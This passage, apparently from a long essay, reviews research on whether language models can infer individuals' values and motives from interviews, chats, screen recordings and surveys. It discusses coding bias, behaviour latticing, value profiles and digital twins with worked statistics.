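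### Errors that a bigger sample keeps

Good transcripts are of little use if they are coded unreliably. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had language models annotate open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazaar, Bangladesh, for research in which aspirations were a central concept. The models' mistakes varied systematically with the characteristics of the person speaking. Simpler programs that the researchers trained on careful human annotations made smaller and less biased errors.

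An invented example shows why this is worse than ordinary inaccuracy. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups express a hope that their children will go to university. The model detects this hope in 90 per cent of the people in group A who express it, but in only 70 per cent of those in group B, who put it in ways the model handles less well. If it never reports a hope that isn't there,

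Measured share = true share × detection rate

which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent for group A and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent for group B. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the model.

With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on this difference is about 14 points, so a careful analyst would dismiss it. With 10,000 in each, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and she would confidently report that parents in group B are less ambitious for their children. A larger sample reduces only the error from interviewing only some people. The model makes the same error in every batch of transcripts, so the average converges on the wrong number. If the model had missed 20 per cent of the hopes in both groups, it would have understated them equally and the comparison would still have been valid.

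A routine check might not catch this. If human coders reviewed a sample drawn equally from both groups, they would agree with the model about 90 per cent of the people. They would have to check each group separately to find that the model is wrong about 5 per cent of the people in A and 15 per cent in B. A platform that used the model to learn individual aims would get them wrong three times as often in group B as in group A.

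Ashwin and colleagues used the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced both, so the size of the errors in the study is out of date. Researchers now give models more of this work. Geiecke and Jaravel built a procedure for coding large numbers of transcripts with a language model, and report that they validated it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude went back over the 80,508 interviews to infer people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains, although the interviewer had not asked about many of these directly. It could infer a career stage for only about half of the people, and Anthropic warns that the inferences could be wrong.

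Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to check whether the remaining ones are spread evenly. Anthropic's regional comparisons are especially vulnerable to uneven errors. Learning was the main wish of 14 per cent of interviewees in Central Asia and 8 per cent worldwide. The difference may come from how people there live, or from how Claude classifies what they write in their own languages. Native speakers could check by coding a few hundred transcripts from each region by hand, though they would also disagree with one another. When two people scored the answers in Guven's experiment for specificity, they gave the same score only 53 per cent of the time.

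### One word for different wishes

Even a faultless coder has to decide when two people want the same thing. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, includes open-ended answers from people around the world about what they want from AI systems. A 2026 study of 1,500 of these answers, from 75 countries, found that most of the values on its list were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Truthfulness was the exception, at 49 per cent. But some of those who asked for it wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinions, and others wanted a system willing to state unpopular views. A system that gave the third group expert consensus would seem evasive to them, even though it would be truthful by the second group's standard.

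People also disagreed about how human a model should seem, and many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do only on request. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity in values. If the criticism is right, even fairly similar people used the same word for different wishes.

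An interviewer can ask what the person means by "truthful". Filing the answer under "truthfulness" then loses the explanation, which a system has to keep if it is to serve that one person.

### Working out a view

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman designed an interview that does keep it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) presents the interview as a way to collect values that could guide how a language model behaves. A participant considers a difficult request that somebody has made to a chatbot and discusses with a language model how the chatbot should respond. The model asks about the reasons for her answer, then writes a value card with a title and a short list of what a person pays attention to when she chooses by that value. For the student, a card about learning might mention moments when a problem she had been unable to solve begins to make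 sense. This is much more informative than "learning and growth", and she can read it and say whether it is right.

Participants then look at cards from other people. The model presents pairs of values with a story about someone who moved from one to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Their judgements form what Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman call a moral graph, a network in which arrows lead from a value to one that people consider wiser in the same situation. The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice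 about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

For a single person, the card describes her own values, while the graph shows what other people think would be wiser, and she may have good reasons to disagree with them. If most participants thought easing off was wiser than striving, an assistant that followed the graph's arrows would tell the student to rest more, whatever she wanted to become. The participants' approval is also approval of the procedure. Someone can feel well represented by a card and still act on a value that never came up, or even choose by it on another day.

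Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law tested something closer to that in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They wanted an AI agent to behave as a particular person thinks it should, rather than follow an average of everyone's opinions. A language model shows the person examples of the agent's behaviour and asks her to criticise them and reflect on her reasons. The researchers then give this dialogue to a second language model, which judges new examples on her behalf. In studies with 30 participants, the second model was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than similar models without the reflective dialogue.

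The sample is small, and the judgements were about an agent's conduct, not anyone's life. But the study tests fit to an individual, which neither Anthropic's percentages nor the sociologists' grades do. It also separates the benefit of reflection from the benefit of having data about the person. However, Blair, Larson and Law describe the dialogue as helping people construct their preferences. If a participant had no settled standard until the model questioned her, the second model is partly predicting a standard that the first one helped her form.

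### Finding an aim or suggesting one

A conversation about someone's hopes can go wrong in the same way. When the interviewer asks the Colombian office worker what greater efficiency would make possible, the interviewer assumes that efficiency is a means to something else. People who just enjoy being quick at their jobs must either disappoint the interviewer or come up with a purpose, and they can name family because nobody will question it.

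The transcript from the man who wanted to be a conductor shows both good and bad interviewing. The model took up an image he had introduced, as textbooks advise. But it also praised almost everything he said and often asked two questions at once. Geiecke and Jaravel found that models of the time had trouble keeping to one question per message. Near the end, he described a period of illness and stress when a chatbot had fed his worries and left him "in a pretty bad mental space for a few days". The interviewer thanked him for describing an experience of "losing your sense of self". He hadn't said that, but he didn't correct it, so any person or model coding the transcript later would find a loss of self in it.

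Some independent evidence suggests that the turn towards family isn't just an effect of the questions. Family also came out near the top in Benjamin's survey of well-being, which asked people to choose between small improvements and had no interviewer whom they might want to please. This supports the general pattern among thousands of people, but it can't show whether a particular man who mentioned his children after the third follow-up had been thinking of them all along.

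Researchers could measure the effect of the wording fairly easily. In a follow-up question, they could ask a random half of a large sample what the saved time would be for, and the other half what doing the job better would mean to them. If the first group talked about family far more often, the question would account for much of the difference. Interviews now cost a few pounds each, so a trial with thousands of people is affordable, which it never was when every interviewer had to be paid.

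For a single person, an easier test is to check whether their answers change over time. The conductor reread his interview three months later and was surprised at how little his views had changed. He still wanted to be the conductor. The interviewer may have found a lasting aim, but the conductor had also kept the transcript and may have grown attached to a good phrase in it.

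## Can a model infer motives from everyday behaviour?

The conductor came up with his phrase in answer to an interviewer's question. A system that watches people use their computers asks no questions, so it can't lead them to an answer and takes up little of their time. It can also pick up habits nobody would think to mention in an interview. But it observes only behaviour, so it faces the inversion problem: different motives can produce the same behaviour. Researchers hope a rich enough record will narrow the possibilities, since a motive that explains twenty different actions is more credible than one that explains a single click.

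### Topics and statements

Early attempts focused on what people do. In *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys*, Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues at Google (2023) studied "interest journeys", which are projects such as learning the ukulele that people pursue through an online platform for weeks or years. About two thirds of survey respondents had recently used the platform for a journey they valued, and most of them had kept one up for more than a month.

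Their system goes through a user's history one item at a time. It compares each item's key terms with those of the user's existing groups, then adds the item to the closest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. A language model then names each group from the titles in it. Given three titles about marine heritage, ancient boats and seafaring in the Philippines, it produced "Philippine Maritime History". Because the system forms groups separately for each user, an item about cooking with herbs can belong to a cookery group for one person and a gardening group for another.

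To test the grouping, the researchers shuffled together pairs of playlists that people had made and had the system separate them. It recovered 82 per cent of the items, while two methods that used the same groups for everybody recovered 29 and 16 per cent. So the system is good at finding topics that a person returns to. But people usually sort playlists by topic, so the test can't show why they return to a topic. Someone with forty guitar lessons in her history may be learning the guitar, or she may find it soothing to watch other people play.

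Christakopoulou and colleagues also found that the recommendations a hundred users received the next day served only about one journey in ten. Searching the platform for the journeys' names raised this to one in four. Google later tested the idea by letting live users browse recommendations by journey. *ALLY*, a set of slides (Christakopoulou, 2024), reports 2.63 per cent more engaged users, 0.04 per cent more engagement and slightly more varied recommendations. None of these figures measures whether users made progress on their journeys, such as getting better at the guitar.

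*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses everything on a person's screen, rather than only their activity on one platform. It takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and one model transcribes it. A second model writes short statements about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, then looks up earlier statements on the same subject and revises them. Shaikh and colleagues call the collection of statements a General User Model.

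One of their examples draws on the first author's fondness for ice cream. The system first states, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. After finding that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it revises the statement to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises its confidence to 10, although the revised statement is further from the evidence. Sending the recipes strongly supports an interest in ice cream, but it is much weaker evidence of distraction, which is a judgement about how the user ought to be spending the time.

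Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged 76 per cent of a sample of its statements accurate. Five others, who ran it on their computers for five days, judged 79 per cent accurate. The researchers point out that this kind of accuracy is easy to reach. A stripped-down version that read each email separately and never revised anything scored 74 per cent.

The full version's advantage lay in its confidence scores. The researchers assessed these with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The full version scored 0.17 on emails. On screen recordings, which are richer data, it scored 0.28, worse than that constant guess, mainly because it gave low confidence to true statements.

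Shaikh and colleagues recognise that an assistant could understand a person accurately and still serve them badly. It might learn that a doctoral student loves ice cream and cancel meetings with the student's adviser to make time for it. The researchers report, half in jest, that they disagree about whether this would be a mistake.

### How behaviour latticing works

Zhao and colleagues used this project's screen recorder and set out to explain behaviour as well as describe it. They call an inference about a person's underlying motivation an insight. An insight must be accurate, and it must be deep, meaning that it gives a reason for what the person does. Their algorithm, behaviour latticing, builds insights in layers, which they illustrate with the example of Amy, the academic who writes in Overleaf.

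The bottom layer, L₀, consists of observations from single sessions, where a session is one chat thread or one day at the computer. In one, Amy asks ChatGPT to make the discussion section of her paper more "theoretically grounded", then changes her mind: "let's stick to refining. this is too pretentious." In another, she repeatedly adjusts ChatGPT's text to match her own tone.

To build the next layer, L₁, a reasoning model groups observations that form a recurring pattern or conflict with one another, then writes an insight for each group. From the observations about Amy's writing, it infers that she wants AI to speed up her work, but that this clashes with her strong personal voice. Each insight has a title, a short description and links to the observations behind it. An observation can support several insights or none.

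For L₂, the model repeats the step on the insights from different sessions. It looks for insights that recur, appear only in certain settings or contradict each other. Amy's final insight is that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. A note limits this to how she presents academic work. Anyone who doubts the insight can follow the links down through L₁ to her remark about pretentiousness. The researchers stop at three layers because further layers risk becoming too abstract.

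Overlapping groups are meant to catch connections that a search for similar material would miss. A standard method grouped Amy's messages about Fleet Week, a public event with an air show, because they shared a subject. Latticing connected three less similar observations: she had asked ChatGPT whether her results made sense, had used another chatbot to turn her notes into prose, and was writing about people who rely too much on AI. It also connected one study participant's habits of checking Instagram likes, programming rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judges himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but would not have connected them.

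Each layer also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Amy may use the word "pretentious" because she worries about how readers will see her, or because she just dislikes that style of writing. The links show which evidence the model used, but not whether the conclusion follows from it. Even the bottom layer involves some interpretation. Zhao and colleagues define observations as factual descriptions, but their instructions for producing them include inferring what users think or feel from what they do.

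The instructions for the next layer require at least three insights, define an insight as a "remarkable realization" and recommend looking for contradictions. The model has to produce three even when nothing remarkable happened that day. This may partly explain why one participant found some insights "dramatized". The researchers suggest that letting the model decline to interpret could help.

### Deeper, but as accurate?

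In the first evaluation, nine graduate students and research assistants in computer science recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated equal numbers of statements from latticing and from a General User Model, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The two kinds of statement are easy to tell apart. For example, the General User Model produced the correct statement that one participant used a timer website during his work sessions. Latticing produced the insight that he uses productivity tools with the intention of working but doesn't always follow them, and that he often turns to them only after tasks have piled up.

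The researchers measured depth by asking whether a statement "reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do". Latticing averaged 1.17 and the General User Model averaged −0.37, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. On accuracy, latticing averaged 1.30 and the General User Model averaged 1.72.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that latticing adds depth "without sacrificing accuracy", because a t-test on the accuracy ratings gave p = 0.08. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 8 per cent of such studies. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this figure is below 5 per cent. The methods may be equally accurate, but missing that threshold doesn't show that they are, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

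The gap is 0.42 points. A rough calculation from the reported averages and test result gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 points in favour of latticing to 0.9 points against it. One point separates "agree" from "somewhat agree", so latticing may have lost no accuracy or nearly a whole step. The uncertainty is greater still for people in general, because nine similar people supplied all the ratings. The gap is not significant by the test used in this calculation, but it is significant (p = 0.04) by the Wilcoxon test in the paper's appendix, which uses the ranking of the differences instead of their exact sizes.

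To show that accuracy was about equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a loss they would consider negligible. If they had chosen half a point, they would have needed enough ratings to rule out a larger one. They expected some loss, because an explanation of why someone uses a timer is easier to get wrong than a report that he uses one. Many people might accept that loss in return for the extra depth.

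The depth scores have a different weakness, since they record the reader's impression of a statement. People tend to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. For example, a statement that someone sets up productivity tools only after work has piled up would fit plenty of graduate students.

### An assistant called Dawn

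For the second evaluation, Zhao and colleagues built an assistant called Dawn that uses the insights to decide how to help. Twelve new participants, all students, recorded their screens. Dawn formed insights from the first three days and used the last day to identify the tasks each person was working on. It kept only the tasks where a model estimated that knowing the user would make a large difference, then chose the two most relevant insights for each and proposed actions that an AI agent could carry out. A baseline assistant proposed actions for the same tasks using information about the task itself, such as the topic of a grant proposal and who else was writing it.

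One participant had to write a report on AI and social media. The baseline proposed an outline with key points for each section. Dawn had inferred that the participant switched between platforms and browsed social media to cope with difficult work, and did so more when she felt uncertain. It proposed dividing the report into very small tasks, each with a clear finishing point, and scheduling breaks between them.

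Participants rated 140 proposed actions, 70 from each assistant, on scales from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the baseline's (p = 0.01). Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This doesn't prove that they were equally useful, but the averages show no sign that addressing deeper needs made Dawn's proposals less useful. Of Dawn's 70 proposals, participants gave 28 a 6 or 7 for addressing their needs, but they gave ten a 1 or 2.

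The comparison favoured Dawn because of the way it selected tasks. Dawn's advantage would probably shrink over a whole working day, since any competent assistant could do many of the tasks. It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from knowing the individual. Small tasks and scheduled breaks might help almost any student with a report to write. The researchers could have tested this by also having Dawn propose actions based on another participant's insights. If those actions had scored lower, they could have attributed the difference to what Dawn knew about each person.

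Participants mostly rated plans. When an agent carried out a sample of the proposals, it completed 72 per cent of them, and the average quality rating was slightly below the middle of the scale. For a grant application, it used outdated or unsuitable information from the participant's files. An assistant may therefore identify the right need but meet it poorly.

### Wrong about what, why or whether it matters

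One participant received an insight that described the time he spent cooking with friends as in tension with his research. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem. This differs from an ordinary inaccuracy. It helps to separate errors of fact, motive and value judgement because each needs a different remedy.

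Errors of fact concern what a person does and how typical it is. A General User Model treated a phishing email as evidence of its recipient's interests. Latticing recorded one of Zhao's participants only during her spring break, and several of the resulting insights described who she was that week rather than how she sees herself in general. Even accurate recordings can support a false generalisation. These errors are the easiest to repair. A better filter would remove the phishing email, and another month of recording would show the student in term time.

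A mistake about someone's motives can persist however long they are recorded. Latticing inferred that another participant browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work. Zhao and colleagues count this as an incorrect interpretation that read too much into things she did without thinking. If she often browses during busy weeks, a longer recording will contain more examples, and the wrong explanation will seem better supported. Asking her is the obvious remedy, although people don't always know why they do things.

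The system correctly noticed that cooking took time from the cook's research, but its value judgement was mistaken. Whether he should cook less depends on how he wants to divide his time, which no record of his evenings contains. The computer science student from the beginning produces much the same kind of evidence when a newspaper article takes time from her sorting assignment. But she wants to put her studies first, whereas the cook is content with his evenings. Latticing looks for tensions, so it can find both, but it needs something more from each person to learn which ones they want to resolve.

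Value judgements matter most once an assistant acts on them. An assistant that shared the system's view of the cook might have filled his evenings with research, and he might have let it, because he had already begun to wonder whether his life was in disarray.

### Which self should a system serve?

The cook spends his evenings with friends and his working day with other researchers, and he may care about different things in the two settings. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) study such differences. They point out that a woman may insist on her own judgement with a colleague but defer to her mother's on the same question. They call the values a person expresses within a particular relationship "demonstrated values".

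Users of the Value Faces system upload chat histories from services such as WhatsApp and Slack, one for each relationship. The system splits each history into separate conversations wherever there is a gap of more than two hours between messages. A language model then rates how strongly the user expresses each of ten basic values, such as achievement, security and tradition, from 1 to 5. It can also record that a conversation contains no evidence about a value, so that a lack of evidence doesn't count as opposition. The system averages the ratings into a profile for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations than to small talk. One user was rated higher on achievement and power with an academic adviser than in other relationships.

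Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat histories. The researchers tested whether they could use the profiles to match a conversation to the relationship it came from, after leaving that conversation out of the profiles. The odds of a correct match were twice those of guessing. With four relationships to choose from, a guess would be right 25 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 3), and doubling the odds to 2 to 3 would raise that to 40 per cent. The profiles therefore differ, but most single conversations would still be hard to match to a relationship.

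Before seeing any of the results, participants had also written down how they thought their values differed between relationships. Their answers corresponded to the system's with an odds ratio of 1.78, where 1 would mean no association. The profiles could not have influenced these answers, whereas Zhao's participants judged insights they had just read.

Koo and colleagues treat no profile as more authentic than another. This works because they built Value Faces for reflection, and a user can look at several versions of herself without choosing between them. An assistant that acts for her often has to choose. Suppose the computer science student values security when she talks to her parents, achievement with her professor and pleasure with her friends. When she asks for help with a message to her mother, the assistant can reasonably use the profile for that relationship. But if she asks whether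 to spend the summer in a research laboratory or at a paid job near home, all three profiles are relevant.

Averaging the profiles would produce a description that doesn't match how she behaves with anyone. If the assistant weighted each profile by the number of messages, her most talkative friend would have the most influence over her career. The profile with the strongest evidence might also describe something she wants to change, such as her anxiety for her parents' approval. The profiles could help her notice this and decide what to do about it, but she would still have to make the decision herself.

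Systems that record a screen have the same difficulty, though it is less visible because they combine everything into one account. Latticing did detect some of it, finding that one participant was rigorous and organised when working around others but switched frequently between tasks when alone. An assistant could try to make his private work more like his public work, but he may regard the task-switching as the way he thinks and the rigour as a performance. Recording a computer screen also leaves out much of life. Participants in Shaikh's study noticed that the system had no record of what they did on their phones.

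### The price of watching

Cost matters if these methods are to work for millions of people. Interest journeys are relatively cheap to find because the platform already has the records. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that a model named a journey almost as well from its last eleven titles as from all of them. Screen recording requires much more computation. Shaikh and colleagues used a model with 72 billion parameters to read the screenshots and another with 70 billion to write the statements, and ran both on H100 data-centre processors. Zhao and colleagues used four commercial models, including a small one that transcribed the screenshots in batches of ten. Neither group reports the computing cost per user.

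If recording cost 10 cents per person per day, four days for 100 million users would cost $40 million, which a large platform could easily afford, but a full year would cost $3.65 billion. Four days may not be enough, as the student on spring break shows, and people's aims also change, so a platform would have to record them more than once. Cheaper models would reduce the cost. Shaikh and colleagues hope eventually to run theirs on people's own computers, which would also keep the recordings there.

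Getting people's consent may be harder than getting money. For the five-day trial, Shaikh and colleagues recruited only acquaintances and acquaintances of acquaintances, because the software required so much trust. One participant told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Their university's ethics board allowed at most five participants. The researchers paid each participant $75, and two wanted to keep using the system afterwards.

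Zhao's participants could pause the recording and delete images before any analysis, and the software discarded screenshots with signs of banking or health sites. These precautions make consent more meaningful, but they also remove evidence. In Benjamin's survey of well-being, a woman who valued health because she was ill could give the same answers as an athlete. A system could use the health pages they visited to tell them apart, but Zhao's software discards those screenshots.

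A user can consent only for herself, but her screen also shows what other people write to her. Zhao and colleagues told their transcription model that the user had agreed to include any names and emails, but their instructions don't mention the people those names and emails belong to. One participant in the email study was a little surprised when a General User Model produced statements that named friends. Value Faces replaces names with generic labels and deletes the messages after analysis, but the model still processes both sides of each conversation. If 100 million people recorded their screens, the recordings would include messages from many people who had refused to install the software.

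## How closely do the inferences match people's own reports?

Koo's participants described their values before seeing any of the system's results. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) made a similar comparison by having people fill in a standard questionnaire and a language model answer it for them from their chats.

### Fifty-seven questions about values

Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and posed as a human friend. They had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes, but on average they talked for over three hours and sent 159 messages. Day's instructions were to keep up a casual conversation and learn more about its friend, with no mention of values, so people talked about exams, video games and Thai food.

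The questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, covers 19 values with three statements each. One statement about power is "It is important to her to be wealthy". People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through each person's chats and rated all 57 statements as if it were that person, citing the messages that supported each rating.

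The model gave the same rating as the person 30.1 per cent of the time, and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. For whole values, the model's scores and people's own had a rank correlation of about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

### How good is 64 per cent?

These figures need a baseline. Suppose the person and the model both rolled a die for every item. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of ratings, 6 match exactly and another 10 differ by one point, so

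Exact matches by chance = 6/36 = 16.7 per cent

Matches within one point by chance = 16/36 = 44.4 per cent

The model beat random guessing by 13 percentage points on exact matches and by 19 on matches within one point. But people's ratings aren't spread evenly across the scale. Nearly everybody claims to be a dependable friend, so a model can do well on that item by giving everybody a high rating. Suppose people's ratings of such an item are 40 per cent sixes, 40 per cent fives and 20 per cent fours, and the model's ratings have the same spread but no connection to the individual. The two sets of ratings would still match exactly 36 per cent of the time and be within one point 84 per cent of the time. On the real items about dependability, the model's figures were 38 and 79 per cent.

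Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that corrects for this, called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap if the ratings were paired at random)

A kappa of 0 means that the model did no better than if someone had shuffled its ratings, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some values look very different on this measure:

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
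|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Dependability | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Public image ("face") | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For independent thought, the model's rating was within one point of the person's own rating in three out of four cases, but the model could barely tell who valued it more. For humility, its ratings were generally further off, but it was much better at telling people apart. The average kappa over all 19 values is about 0.25, which means the squared errors were typically only a quarter smaller than if the ratings had been shuffled.

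The correlation of 0.58 may also partly reflect general knowledge about people. If most people put helping their friends above owning expensive things, a model that has learned this pattern will rank a stranger's values roughly correctly. As with Dawn, a comparison with somebody else's profile would have shown how much the personal evidence added.

The researchers showed participants pairs of charts without revealing where each came from. When the choice was between the chart from their own survey and the model's, 15 of the 20 said their own represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread several survey questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. So some of the disagreement was due to the survey, and even a perfect model would not have matched every rating.

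### Silence, shame and a cheap kebab

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction, meaning the freedom to think and act for themselves, and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up this bias in training. A system with the same bias would serve a devout user worse than a free-thinking one, because it would keep assuming that the devout user valued tradition less, and self-direction more, than she did.

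The model also treated topics that had never come up as unimportant. One participant rated caring for nature a 6, but the model gave it a 2, although he had talked about meditation and thought the connection was obvious. Another man rated national security a 5, and the model gave it a 2. It explained that he had never mentioned the subject, which partly persuaded him, though few people discuss national security in casual conversation with a friend. Value Faces could have left such a value unrated, but here the model had to rate every item.

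In other cases the model had evidence and misinterpreted it. A woman had told Day that she lived "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model concluded that avoiding public shame mattered greatly to her (6). She rated it 3, because her embarrassment was a private feeling and she didn't much care what others thought. The model also treated another participant's cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't want to be wealthy.

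The model's answers were still coherent. Psychologists measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when someone who agrees with one item for a value tends to agree with the others. The median alpha was 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for the participants. But alpha would also be high if the model inferred a person's value wrongly and based its answers to all three items on that mistake.

### As they are, or as they would like to be

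The researchers told participants to answer "based on who you are, not who you'd like to be". That was sensible for a study of present values, but it means the results can't show whether a model can learn aspirations.

In a term when ChatGPT does her assignments, the computer science student might honestly choose 3 for the item "It is important to her to figure things out herself" while wishing she could choose 6. A model that answered 3 would be scored as correct even without detecting that wish, while one that inferred the wish and answered 6 would be wrong by three points. Some of the model's overestimates of self-direction might be of this kind, if people told Day about the independent lives they hoped to lead, but the study can't separate these from bias.

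Researchers could adapt the method by having people fill in the questionnaire twice, once as they are and once as they would like to be. The model would have to predict the difference between the two sets of answers, and do so better than a simple rule that moved everybody towards the same ideal, since most people would probably like to be a little kinder and more independent. People may not keep the two sets of answers entirely separate, though. One of Yun's participants thought that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves.

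### What most people want

A much larger experiment can be used to estimate how closely a model can match people's answers using only general knowledge. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave Americans pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each biography included work, family, hobbies and cause of death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They also gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before the human results were published, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

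Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61 per cent of the time. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice 74 per cent of the time. From these figures, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30 per cent of the time. Without this noise, about 80 per cent of people would prefer the more popular life in a typical pair and 20 per cent the other. Their estimates make it possible to work out how often different predictors would match a person's choice:

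| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | about 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what the majority prefers | 71% |
| The same person four weeks earlier | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of what this person prefers | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers are steadier and partly because it chose the life most people prefer in an estimated 86 to 92 per cent of cases. Its accuracy was already close to 71 per cent, the most a model can reach without knowing anything about the individual. A model could gain the remaining 14 points, up to 85 per cent, only by learning how each person differs from the majority. The 85 per cent is a rough guide because it assumes that people choose either by a settled preference or at random.

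Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to improve the model's predictions for individuals by giving it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, risk, money and a long life. Neither version meaningfully improved the predictions. They suggest that models may not learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences because many of the texts used in training reveal little about the writer. The researchers do not claim to have recovered any particular person's preferences.

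The results for groups are impressive. The researchers calculated how much extra income would make up for the differences between life stories. The values implied by GPT-5.4's direct answers were very close to the human ones on average, and explained 84 per cent of the variation in them. When the model reasoned first, it predicted choices better but estimated the value of some features of a life less accurately, and it gave a long life too much weight relative to income. Such a model could be useful to a government that wanted to know how Americans weigh income against longevity. But the student would learn only which of two careers most Americans would choose, which she could have found out from a survey.

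### Digital twins

Eight attitude questions provide little information about a person. Researchers who build digital twins give a model far more, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey answers, and have it answer new questions as that person would. Companies already sell digital twins, and one start-up based on this research recently raised $100 million.

The early results looked strong. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises two of the main projects. Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins' normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, was 83 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for twins built from demographic facts alone. Twin-2K-500 built twins from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Those twins were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after normalisation.

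Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's consistency when she answers the same questions again. This is fair in one way, because nobody can predict answers that change from week to week. The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people were about 82 per cent consistent (0.72/0.88). But dividing by consistency does not correct for matches that anyone could get by guessing.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the participants in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their digital twins. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also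 measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

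The 75 per cent here is close to the earlier study's 72 per cent, but it looks far less impressive. A model that knew nothing about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy. If people were as consistent on these questions as on the earlier study's, even random answers would have a normalised accuracy of about 77 per cent.

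The twins look better when judged by correlation than by accuracy. Suppose two classmates rate their sense of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each classmate, but only the twins show which classmate feels more in control. On one question about lack of control, personal data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 and hardly changed the accuracy. The model therefore learned something about individuals from the 500 answers, but very little on most questions, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

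Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. The researchers tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings, but the best average correlation was 0.23. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be compared with the same baselines, because a model that predicts people's answers better in general would also raise the generic version's score.

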